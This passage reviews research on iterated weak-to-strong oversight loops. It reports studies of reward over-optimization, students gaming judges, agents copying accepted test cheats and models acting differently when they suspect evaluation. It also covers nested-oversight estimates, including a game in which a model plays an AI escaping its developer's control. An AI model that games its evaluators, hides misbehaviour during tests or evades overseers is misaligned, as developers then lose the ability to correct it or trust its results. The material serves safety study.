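Anchor labels are the most direct way to find out whether the evaluator is getting worse. Developers need two sets. The first contains the same outputs in every round, and if a new evaluator judges them differently from its predecessor, its standards have changed. An evaluator that has fallen behind its students would still score just as well on these old outputs, so the second set consists of fresh labels for a random sample of each new student's outputs. Developers must keep both sets out of training, or the evaluator could learn the answers.

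Detecting a slow decline takes many trusted labels. If an evaluator's accuracy fell from 90% to 88% in one round, developers would need about 3,800 trusted labels per round to have an 80% chance of noticing, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take only about 200 per round. With only a few hundred labels per round, the loop could therefore run for several rounds before anyone noticed the problem. Comparing each evaluator with the first one, rather than with its immediate predecessor, helps because small losses add up to one large enough to detect.

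These figures assume that the trusted labels are correct. In *TASTE*, before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. If each pair of proposals has a right answer, and researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, then each is right about 62% of the time. An evaluator whose true accuracy fell from 90% to 80% would appear to fall from about 60% to 57% when measured against such labels. Developers would need over 6,000 labels per round to detect the drop, instead of 200.

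As tasks get harder, people's anchor labels gradually become less accurate and developers need more of them, until the labels are no better than guesses and no number is enough. Baig and colleagues improved agreement by having researchers discuss the proposals and by keeping only the clear cases. Discussion makes the labels better, but keeping only the clear cases also makes the test easier, so an evaluator could pass it and still fail on cases that experts find difficult.

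The same thing happens if people label only the outputs they understand. An evaluator that is 98% accurate on routine outputs but guesses on the hardest ones would then score 98% in every round.

People's best guesses can't solve this problem either. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to any imperfect judge, including a human. Once people are less accurate than the student, their verdicts are also proxy scores, and correcting them would require more accurate labels from another source.

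## How can an evaluator become more accurate without new human labels?

When people can no longer label a student's outputs reliably, the evaluator needs another source of information about which outputs are good. It could learn from its own judgments, from an objective check such as running a program, or from a more knowledgeable model. Learning from its own judgments takes the fewest resources but is the most puzzling option, because it is hard to see how a model could learn anything new from itself.

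### Learning from its own judgments

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a single model both to answer questions and to grade its own answers. They started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on two small sets of human data: 3,200 instructions with good answers, and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

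1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The model trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer of a pair more likely without needing a separate reward model.

Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The share of pairs on which its grading agreed with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. Neither round included new grading examples, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because it got better at following instructions in general. This is encouraging for the loop, which depends on the model becoming a better judge as it gets better at tasks.

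However, the human data improved the model's grading far more than self-training did. Before the model was trained on the grading examples, it agreed with human rankings only 65.1% of the time. Human data added 13.6 percentage points, and self-training added another 3. The average answer also more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which may explain some of the higher win rate, since model judges tend to rate long answers higher. The model hardly improved at mathematics and logic.

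The judge may have improved so little because nothing in the loop trained it to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds that training. The model writes 11 judgments of the same answer, compares them in pairs, and learns to prefer the judgments that win. Four rounds raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% when the model trained only on its answers.

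Only the first two rounds trained the judge, and by then the model had already developed a bias toward higher scores. When comparing two judgments, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. Its average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7, which left little room to separate good answers from very good ones.

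In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) train an evaluator on model-written pairs of answers. For each instruction, a model writes an answer, then makes up a similar but different instruction and answers that one. The second answer should be a poor response to the original instruction, so the researchers can label the first as better without relying on humans or the evaluator's own opinion. The evaluator writes up to 15 judgments of each pair, and the researchers train it on one that reaches the right verdict. They then repeat the process with the improved evaluator.

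The table shows how the three evaluators changed, in percent. RewardBench is a standard set of answers for testing judges.

| Evaluator and test | Start | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding: agreement with human rankings | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 | – | – | – |
| Meta-rewarding: agreement with GPT-4 | 51.5 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 57.4 | – |
| Self-taught: RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
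| Self-taught: agreement with people on MT-Bench | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 |

The meta-rewarding figures come from only 170 pairs of answers, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The Llama model scored 56.0% before this training.

The self-taught evaluator made about two thirds of its RewardBench gain in the first round, and its agreement with people on MT-Bench barely changed. It improved most on difficult chat questions, from 58.9% to 84.2%. Those questions may resemble the constructed pairs, in which the worse answer is good but responds to the wrong instruction. Learning to spot such mismatches is useful, but it probably does not help much with an answer that addresses the right question and contains a subtle mistake. Some of the information also came from a different model, Mixtral, which wrote the pairs and the first judgments.

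### Why self-training runs out

A model can improve by judging its own work only if it judges better than it produces. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as

gap = accuracy of the answers the evaluator keeps − accuracy of all the answers

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and when grading those answers accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, then out of every 100 answers it accepts 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones. The accepted answers are therefore 69% correct, 9 points higher than the full set. Training on them can raise the model's accuracy to about 69%. But if the model grades consistently, it will accept nearly all of its new answers, so another round of filtering will remove few of them.

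This is roughly what happened when Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics problems, using models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every model size. The models' answers also became less varied. Given many attempts at a problem, a model became less likely to get at least one right, probably because it had failed to recognise some rare correct answers and training had then made them even rarer.

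On trivia questions, the gap was too small to be useful. It stayed below one percentage point, since a model that does not remember a fact cannot check it from memory either. On small sudoku puzzles, most models gained nothing from checking their own answers, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 was an exception. It solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but keeping only the grids it approved raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. So a task that is easy to judge in principle helps only if the evaluator has learned to judge it.

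Song and colleagues also let different models judge each other. The gap was larger when a more capable evaluator judged the same student, and smaller when the same evaluator judged a more capable student, whose mistakes were harder to detect. A weak evaluator sometimes could not improve a strong student's answers at all. Both models become more capable in the loop, so these effects work against each other. When one model did both jobs, the gap, measured as a share of the room for improvement, grew with the amount of pretraining, though only for some ways of asking for a verdict. This is the most encouraging result for the loop, since it suggests that replacing the evaluator with a model that has had more pretraining can restore an advantage that further self-training would use up.

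Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the limit in terms of information. Self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, but it can make existing knowledge easier to use, a process they call sharpening. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. The ideal result of training is

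new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β) = (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If β is 1, training squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1. A model that gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would then give them about 66%, 24% and 11%. If the reward is recalculated from the new model, as in the repeated process that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the leading answer reaches 87% after a second round.

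Making a model more confident in its leading answer is an improvement only if that answer is right; otherwise it reinforces a mistake. Evaluators that write out their reasoning do more than look up a probability, but they still cannot find a fact that is nowhere in the model.

### What happens when a student trains against the evaluator

Levelling off is fairly harmless, but a student that keeps training for a higher score can also become worse while its score rises. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this over-optimization as the stage at which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

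Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model stand in for people. Its verdicts counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on those verdicts, then trained students to please the smaller models. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's outputs have moved from where they began. The true reward followed one formula when the evaluator picked the best of many answers, and another under reinforcement learning:

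best of many: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the evaluator's mistakes reduce them. (This β is unrelated to the one in the sharpening formula.) Setting the slope to zero gives the point where training should stop. With best-of-many selection, true quality peaks halfway to the distance at which all the gains are gone. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, of that distance. The evaluator's own score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to detect the peak.

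Larger evaluators and more training labels led to better results. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, evaluators of every size learned almost nothing. Surprisingly, students with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at nearly the same distance, and the evaluator overrated them by nearly the same amount. The larger student therefore did not exploit the evaluator's mistakes more than the smaller one, although it also gained less from training. Two sizes of an old model are limited evidence, but the result favours weak supervision because it counts against the idea that a stronger student must always be better at fooling a given evaluator.

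*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO, so self-rewarding methods that use DPO are also subject to overoptimization.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives an extreme example. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems without working them out first, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. It then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained to produce answers it would accept. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers, the acceptance rate did not inflate.

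Other judges also accepted more of the student's wrong answers after this training. The share rose from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B, and from 44% to 65% for a panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to approve an answer. Training the student against the whole panel raised the panel's rate to 73%, because the student learned to satisfy all three judges at once. A judge not used in training then accepted 85% of the wrong answers. A panel of evaluators is therefore weak protection if its members look for the same signs of a good answer.

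A judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the student's, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer and reject the student's if unsure. Writing its own answer first made the judge use knowledge it already had. It could solve 93% of these problems by itself, but seeing an answer had led it to agree.

Committing to a solution first only works if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming experiment, judges chose their favourite of 16 programs, and Zhou compared their approval with the results of hidden tests. Committing first reduced the overestimate of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it raised the overestimate from 59 to 64 points. A supervisor well behind its student would often be in the smaller judge's position.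 The mathematics experiment was also not really weak-to-strong, since the judge could reason about problems the student had to answer without reasoning.

The same training does not always cause this damage. A larger Gemma model's acceptance rate became inflated in three of five runs and stayed flat in the other two. The overestimate also cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so if a student is right 84% of the time, its judge can wrongly accept at most 16% of its answers. The danger to the loop is therefore greatest on the hardest tasks, where students fail most often and developers most need the evaluator.

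### Does updating the evaluator each round cure this?

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected new labels on the student's latest outputs, trained a new reward model and trained the student again. As in the earlier experiments, a much larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains became small after three rounds.

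In the experiment, training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the student from its original version each round was also safer, because students that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. The loop cannot restart in this way, since each student becomes the next evaluator. Each round of the experiment also used new labels from the stand-in for people, so the result supports adding anchor labels more than it supports letting the evaluator update itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that rewards that come entirely from the model often fail to produce a reliable evaluator, and warns that the student and evaluator can settle together on a new exploit.

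The best evidence on the other side comes from *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026). A Challenger model invents tasks that a Solver does badly on, and the Solver trains to get high scores from a Judge. The Judge then learns from pairs of answers, where the researchers assume which answer is better based on how each was made. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other, an answer the Solver builds up from smaller parts should be better than one it writes in a single attempt.

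A 4-billion-parameter student kept improving for ten rounds with an updated Judge, but levelled off after about three with a frozen one.

| Average score | Before training | Frozen Judge | Updated Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Open-ended tasks | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen Judge accounted for most of the improvement on checkable tasks and more than half on open-ended ones. It started as an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the student, and had already been trained on a large set of preferences. Over ten rounds, the student may have learned most of what such a judge could teach it, while the updates kept the Judge's verdicts accurate on harder tasks. Updates that do this would be useful within a round of the loop, but this does not show that a judge can keep up once the student overtakes it.

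### Checks that do not depend on a judge

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from fixed rules, regardless of how plausible the proof looks. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. The checker can be far simpler than the prover. A superintelligent prover could find a proof that no person would have thought of, and the checker would test it in the same way as a student's homework. Unless the checker has a bug, training against it cannot produce an invalid proof that passes.

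A reader can easily miss a sign error in the middle of a long proof. Lean would reject a proof that relied on such an error, provided the formal statement had the right sign.

People still have to read the statement being proved. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The checker will accept a very short proof, which will be valid but will prove an uninteresting claim. Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes much less work than reading a long proof. But if the model writes both the statement and the proof, and its reward depends on acceptance, training could favour statements that are easy to prove over ones that express the intended claim.

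Such a check is useful for the loop because it supplies new ground truth in every round. Developers could train an evaluator to predict which informal arguments turn into proofs that pass, then use it on arguments that nobody has formalised. It is uncertain how far this skill would carry over to other subjects. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter was excellent on chess but close to guessing on multiple-choice questions.

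Most outside checks cover less of the task than a proof checker does. In biology, for example, an experiment can show whether switching off one gene affects another, but not whether a model's explanation of the result is sound. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses known experimental results to label the steps of 351,000 such explanations. Models continue each explanation several times from a given step, and the step counts as good if at least half of the continuations reach the right result. Other models are given the right result and grade the step directly. The method then sorts the labels by how much the graders agree, both on that step and on similar ones. The new information comes from the experiments. Checking for agreement helps remove scattered mistakes, but a false step that often leads to the right result could still pass.

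An incomplete check can be exploited in much the same way as a model judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that rewrote a judge's instructions and kept whichever version came closest to expert ratings of code. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned no ratings, so the surrounding program gave everything a 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software kept the rewrite. Wahi now lets mechanical checks overrule a judge's approval, but never the reverse. The rule is sensible, though this failure began in the mechanical part of the system.

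### Which alignment questions have outside checks?

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) is optimistic that people can turn any well-defined question about a model's behaviour into a program that runs experiments on the model. One of his example programs tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test. It generates tasks, gives them to the model with and without a label marking them as a safety evaluation, and reports whether answer quality drops by more than 1.5 points out of 10. He plans to train an oversight model on the results of many such programs. He argues that this training data cannot be wrong, because it records what the programs output when they were run.

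That is true of the output but not of how people interpret it. In the sandbagging example, another language model rates the answers, so a student that could fool this model could hide a drop in quality. Using tasks with known answers would remove the judge but restrict the test to those tasks. Steinhardt's claim also depends heavily on the term "well-defined", and many of the hardest questions about alignment concern what people want, which nobody has defined precisely.

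| Question | Possible outside check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | A proof checker | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Does this program work? | Tests | Untested cases, and whether the user wanted this program |
| Does the model do worse when a task looks like a test? | Scores with and without the cue, on tasks with known answers | Other cues, and tasks without known answers |
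| Did the model use files it had no permission to use? | Access logs | What it would do in a different setting |
| Is this advice good for the person who asked? | None, except sometimes the eventual outcome | Nearly everything at the time of the advice |

Outside checks can therefore keep an evaluator accurate about many facts, including some about how a model behaves. They help much less with judging whether a plan is wise or an answer is what someone wanted.

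### Help from a stronger model

A weak evaluator can also draw on a helper's knowledge. The simplest way is critique, in which the helper points out possible faults and the evaluator decides whether they are real. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Critique helps most when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm, as when the critic can name an input that crashes the program.

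If the evaluator cannot confirm the helper's advice, it has to decide how much to trust it. Suppose a helper is right about 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. An evaluator that always follows the helper is also right 90% of the time. A more sceptical evaluator might overrule 40% of the helper's mistakes but also 10% of its correct verdicts, which would make it right only 85% of the time (81% from the correct verdicts it kept and 4% from the mistakes it caught). Scepticism improves accuracy only if the evaluator can tell good advice from bad well enough to correct more mistakes than it introduces.

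Even a highly accurate evaluator may do little to improve the student if its helper is a copy of the student, as in the SciQ experiments with background notes, because the labels then mostly repeat the answers the student would already give. To improve the student, the evaluator must be accurate on questions the student would otherwise get wrong.

Decomposition requires less trust in the evaluator because it breaks a hard problem into parts that a weaker model can handle. J-Zero offers a rare measurement of when this works. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare answers that the Solver built from smaller parts with answers it wrote in a single attempt. The built-up answers were supposed to be better, but they won only 21% of the comparisons in the first round and stayed below half for three rounds. They won about 70% to 80% later, once the Solver had become good enough at the parts.

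In those early rounds, most labels of this kind trained the Judge on the wrong preference. The other kind of pair probably limited the harm because it was more reliable at that stage, with the expected answer winning 88% of the time in the first round. The researchers could detect the problem because they had a much stronger model. Developers at the frontier would not have one, so they would need trusted labels to find out whether decomposition was helping yet.

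Debate gives the evaluator two helpers who argue for opposite answers, so each can expose the other's mistakes. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which one strong model argues for a single answer that may be wrong. Weak judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate also clearly improved on unaided judging when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

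This pattern suggests that debate works mainly by giving the judge relevant facts. A quotation from a hidden passage is useful even to a weak judge, particularly if the opponent can point out when the quotation is misleading. A long argument about mathematics is much less useful to a judge that cannot follow the steps. In the SciQ debates, where the supervisor became less accurate, it could not look up whether a debater's remark settled the question.

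Training the evaluator to use debates may help. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained weak supervisors on inputs that included strong debaters' arguments, then combined several supervisors to label examples for a strong student. The student did better than one trained on ordinary weak labels. But the supervisors learned how much to trust the debaters from ground-truth labels, and that level of trust may be wrong for stronger debaters or harder questions.

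Debate also depends on the two debaters not sharing false beliefs. If both believe a false claim, the debater it hurts may not challenge it, and the judge may not learn that it could be false. Two copies of one model will share most of their false beliefs. Using models from different developers should help somewhat, although Goel and colleagues found that capable models' mistakes are becoming more alike.

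## What if a student or supervisor has aims of its own?

In the failures described so far, students copied faults in their labels or learned to write answers that their judges overrated, but none was working towards anything beyond the score. A more capable model might have an aim of its own, meaning a persistent tendency to bring about some outcome that its developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives the example of a model that has learned to protect or increase its own abilities, or those of its successors, at the expense of the job it was built to do.

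A student like this has a reason to behave well while developers are judging it and then behave differently. In most settings the danger is limited to that one model, but in the loop, a student that passes the alignment check becomes the evaluator and trains its successors. It can give higher grades to outputs that suit its aim, and developers may rely on it to judge whether the next student is aligned. Every later round then starts from a corrupted evaluator, and nothing inside the loop would correct it.

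Anchor labels help less against deliberate misgrading than against honest mistakes. Suppose an evaluator deliberately misgrades one output in 1,000, choosing the ones that matter to its aim. A random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Even if the sample contains one, an evaluator that is otherwise 90% accurate will have made about 100 honest mistakes in the same sample, and the deliberate one may look no different.

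### The nested oversight model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to put numbers on this danger. They study nested oversight, a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They treat each step as a contest between the overseer and a student that is trying to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, and the ratings determine the overseer's chance of winning:

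chance of success in one step = 1 / (1 + 10^((student's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 91% of the time when it is 400 points ahead, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one oversight task, and each model also has a general rating for overall ability. If a model is too weak to do the task, a slight increase in its general rating doesn't raise its task rating. Above that level, the task rating rises linearly with the general rating, then levels off once the model has mastered the task. The slope is the number of task points a model gains for each extra general point, and it can differ between overseeing and evading oversight.

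A chain divides the general gap between the first overseer and the final student into n equal steps. It succeeds only if every step does, so the chances multiply. When both slopes are 1 and nobody has levelled off, the result is

chance of success for the chain = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) / 400))]^n

where G is the general gap, and D is how far the final student's rating at evading oversight exceeds the first overseer's rating at overseeing.

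If the general gap is 400 and the overseer matches the final student at the oversight task, D is 0 and the overseer has a 0.50 chance of successfully overseeing that student in a single step. With two steps, it first oversees an intermediate student that is 200 points worse than the final one at evading oversight, so its chance is 0.76. The intermediate student then becomes the overseer. It is 200 points better at overseeing than the first overseer, so it also has a 0.76 chance against the final student. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.58.

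Suppose the first overseer is 400 points behind the final student at the task, so D is 400. With one step, the overseer's chance of winning is 0.09. With two steps, each overseer's chance rises to 0.24, but both have to win, so the overall chance falls to 0.06.

| Number of steps | Each step, first overseer level | Whole chain | Each step, first overseer 400 behind | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
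| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The two cases differ in whether the overseer has an advantage over a model of equal general ability. Smaller steps bring every contest closer to equal ability. In the first case, the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, so its chance of winning each step rises towards 0.91 as the steps shrink. In the second case, neither side has an advantage at equal ability, so each overseer wins less than half the time however small the steps are, and all of them have to win. Small steps therefore help only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight for models of the same ability. Engels and colleagues prove that when the two are equally hard, as in the second case, one step is best.

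Even in a favourable task, adding steps eventually does harm. Ten steps in the first case give an overall chance of only 0.31, because the 0.89 chance at each step is multiplied ten times, compared with 0.50 for a single step. The best number of steps rises as the task becomes more favourable, towards a limit of one step for every 174 points of general gap. This trade-off differs from the one in the gap model for honest students, where smaller steps let the supervisor stay closer to its students.

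A long chain needs overseers that almost never lose. For a ten-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99% of the time, so every overseer has to be about 790 points ahead of its student at the task. Engels and colleagues also consider a case where developers run whole chains repeatedly and one failure means losing control permanently. The chance of still being in control drops below half after seven runs if each run fails 10% of the time, and after 69 runs if each fails 1% of the time.

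### Estimates from four games

To find out what real ratings look like, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other:

- In Debate, the overseer judges which of two debaters is right.
- In Mafia, a party game, a group tries to identify a hidden opponent.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer decides whether a program contains a deliberate fault.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape its developer's control, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the outcome.

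The researchers fitted ratings to the results and calculated how often the best possible chain would succeed across a general gap of 400 points. The estimates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they fall for larger gaps. The Debate estimate is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get right by guessing.

Encouragingly, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents in Debate and Wargames, and in Mafia, overseers improved faster than opponents. The low estimates for these three games therefore come from how far behind the overseers start. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, ability helped the programmer more than the inspector. Stronger programmers were more likely to produce a faulty program that met the game's other requirements, but they were no better at hiding the faults, so part of their rating reflects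 ordinary programming skill.

These percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, and they call this measure imperfect. The ratings of the models they tested spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the estimate for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. The games are also much simpler than real oversight, and none of them involves training a student.

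The opponents were also instructed to deceive the overseer. A model following such instructions may be clumsier than one that learned to deceive over a long period of training, or it may try harder. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train the opponents, but many of the models were proprietary and could not be fine-tuned in this way.

The experiments covered only single steps, and the calculation for a chain treats the steps as independent. In practice, the paper notes, one step could make later failures more or less likely. A promoted student with aims of its own could deliberately approve a successor that shares them. But developers who catch one bad student will know better what to look for in the next.

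The model also assumes that every student is trying to get past its overseer. If only one student in ten is, independently of the others, then in the two-step chain where each overseer has a 0.76 chance of stopping such a student, the chance of promoting a bad student is about 2.4% per step. The whole chain then succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 58%. Nobody knows the real proportion, and treating it as constant across rounds would be wrong if a bad evaluator makes its students bad too.

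### Traits that pass from supervisor to student

An evaluator can pass on a trait by rewarding outputs that display it, and developers can look for the trait in those outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a channel that is harder to inspect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers instruct a model to be obsessed with cats, then have it do something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers alone sometimes picks up the obsession too, and even answers with cat puns.

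The effect persists when researchers remove references to the trait from the data, and it extends to misaligned behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it also works through computer code and written reasoning. The paper explains the effect as follows: the trait corresponds to a direction in the first model's internal activity that slightly shifts everything the model writes, and the second model learns the same shift.

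*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks, points out that the main threat is a trait nobody has thought to test for. If a model acquires a harmful disposition during development and its outputs are used to train other models, those models could inherit the disposition without any sign of it in the data. A loop that trains every generation on its predecessor's judgments would be highly susceptible to this.

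However, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect does not appear when the two models were built from different starting models. In weak-to-strong training, the student is normally larger than its supervisor and pretrained separately, so the effect should not occur. It could occur if developers build an evaluator and a student from the same pretrained model, or train a model on its own outputs. They may be tempted to, because starting a student from its teacher's parameters often improves training, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes.

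Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found it only with low-rank training (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a model through a small number of added parameters. If that is right, full fine-tuning would avoid the problem. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) cites a LessWrong post arguing that the effect appears at any rank (roughly, however many parameters are added), given enough data and a suitable learning rate.

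We do not know what happens over many rounds, because the experiments cover only one transfer between models. Many of them also pass the trait through text that the first model wrote, whereas an evaluator may supply only grades, which carry much less information. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer and the data determines its size. The same process might therefore also transfer good traits from an aligned evaluator, and the paper tests whether such a teacher can repair a misaligned student.

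When deciding whether to promote a student, developers should consider where it came from as well as how it behaves. If they find a fault in an evaluator, they should suspect every model that learned from its outputs, even if the training data look clean, and especially models built from the same starting model.

### Cheating that spreads without training

A student could also change after promotion because of what it reads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system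 had accepted, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work.

Nobody retrained these models between the two conditions. The researchers' label had a large effect, but rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents who saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

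This matters for the loop because an evaluator would probably run as many copies, which might consult a record of past verdicts. A student could pass every test in isolation and then adopt bad standards from that record. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting each evaluator afresh, without its predecessor's full history, might prevent much of the spread.

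The result also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid used only programming problems with a single faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so we cannot tell how often this would start by itself among evaluators. Still, developers could use their promotion tests to show the candidate other models' bad verdicts, some marked as accepted, and check whether its own verdicts change.

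### Students that suspect a test

A student that behaves well only while developers are judging it must be able to tell when they are, and models are getting better at this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) cites this work as finding that, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

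A model can consider that it may be being tested without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a narrower measure, for which Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, these tools linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

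Two results from November 2026 give different answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a student that cheats less when told it is being tested would defeat a promotion test.

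Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its belief about what the evaluation measured did. Telling it the correct objective improved its results, and telling it a wrong one made them worse. All six models they studied did worse on safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. This is only partly reassuring for a developer deciding on a promotion because, on this evidence, test results can mislead in either direction, and a student with aims of its own would try to work out the objective.

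Training can make the problem worse. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked o3 during reinforcement learning intended only to improve its capabilities. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which it wrote about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. They warn that a model could get through alignment training by working out what the training rewards, without adopting the intended values.

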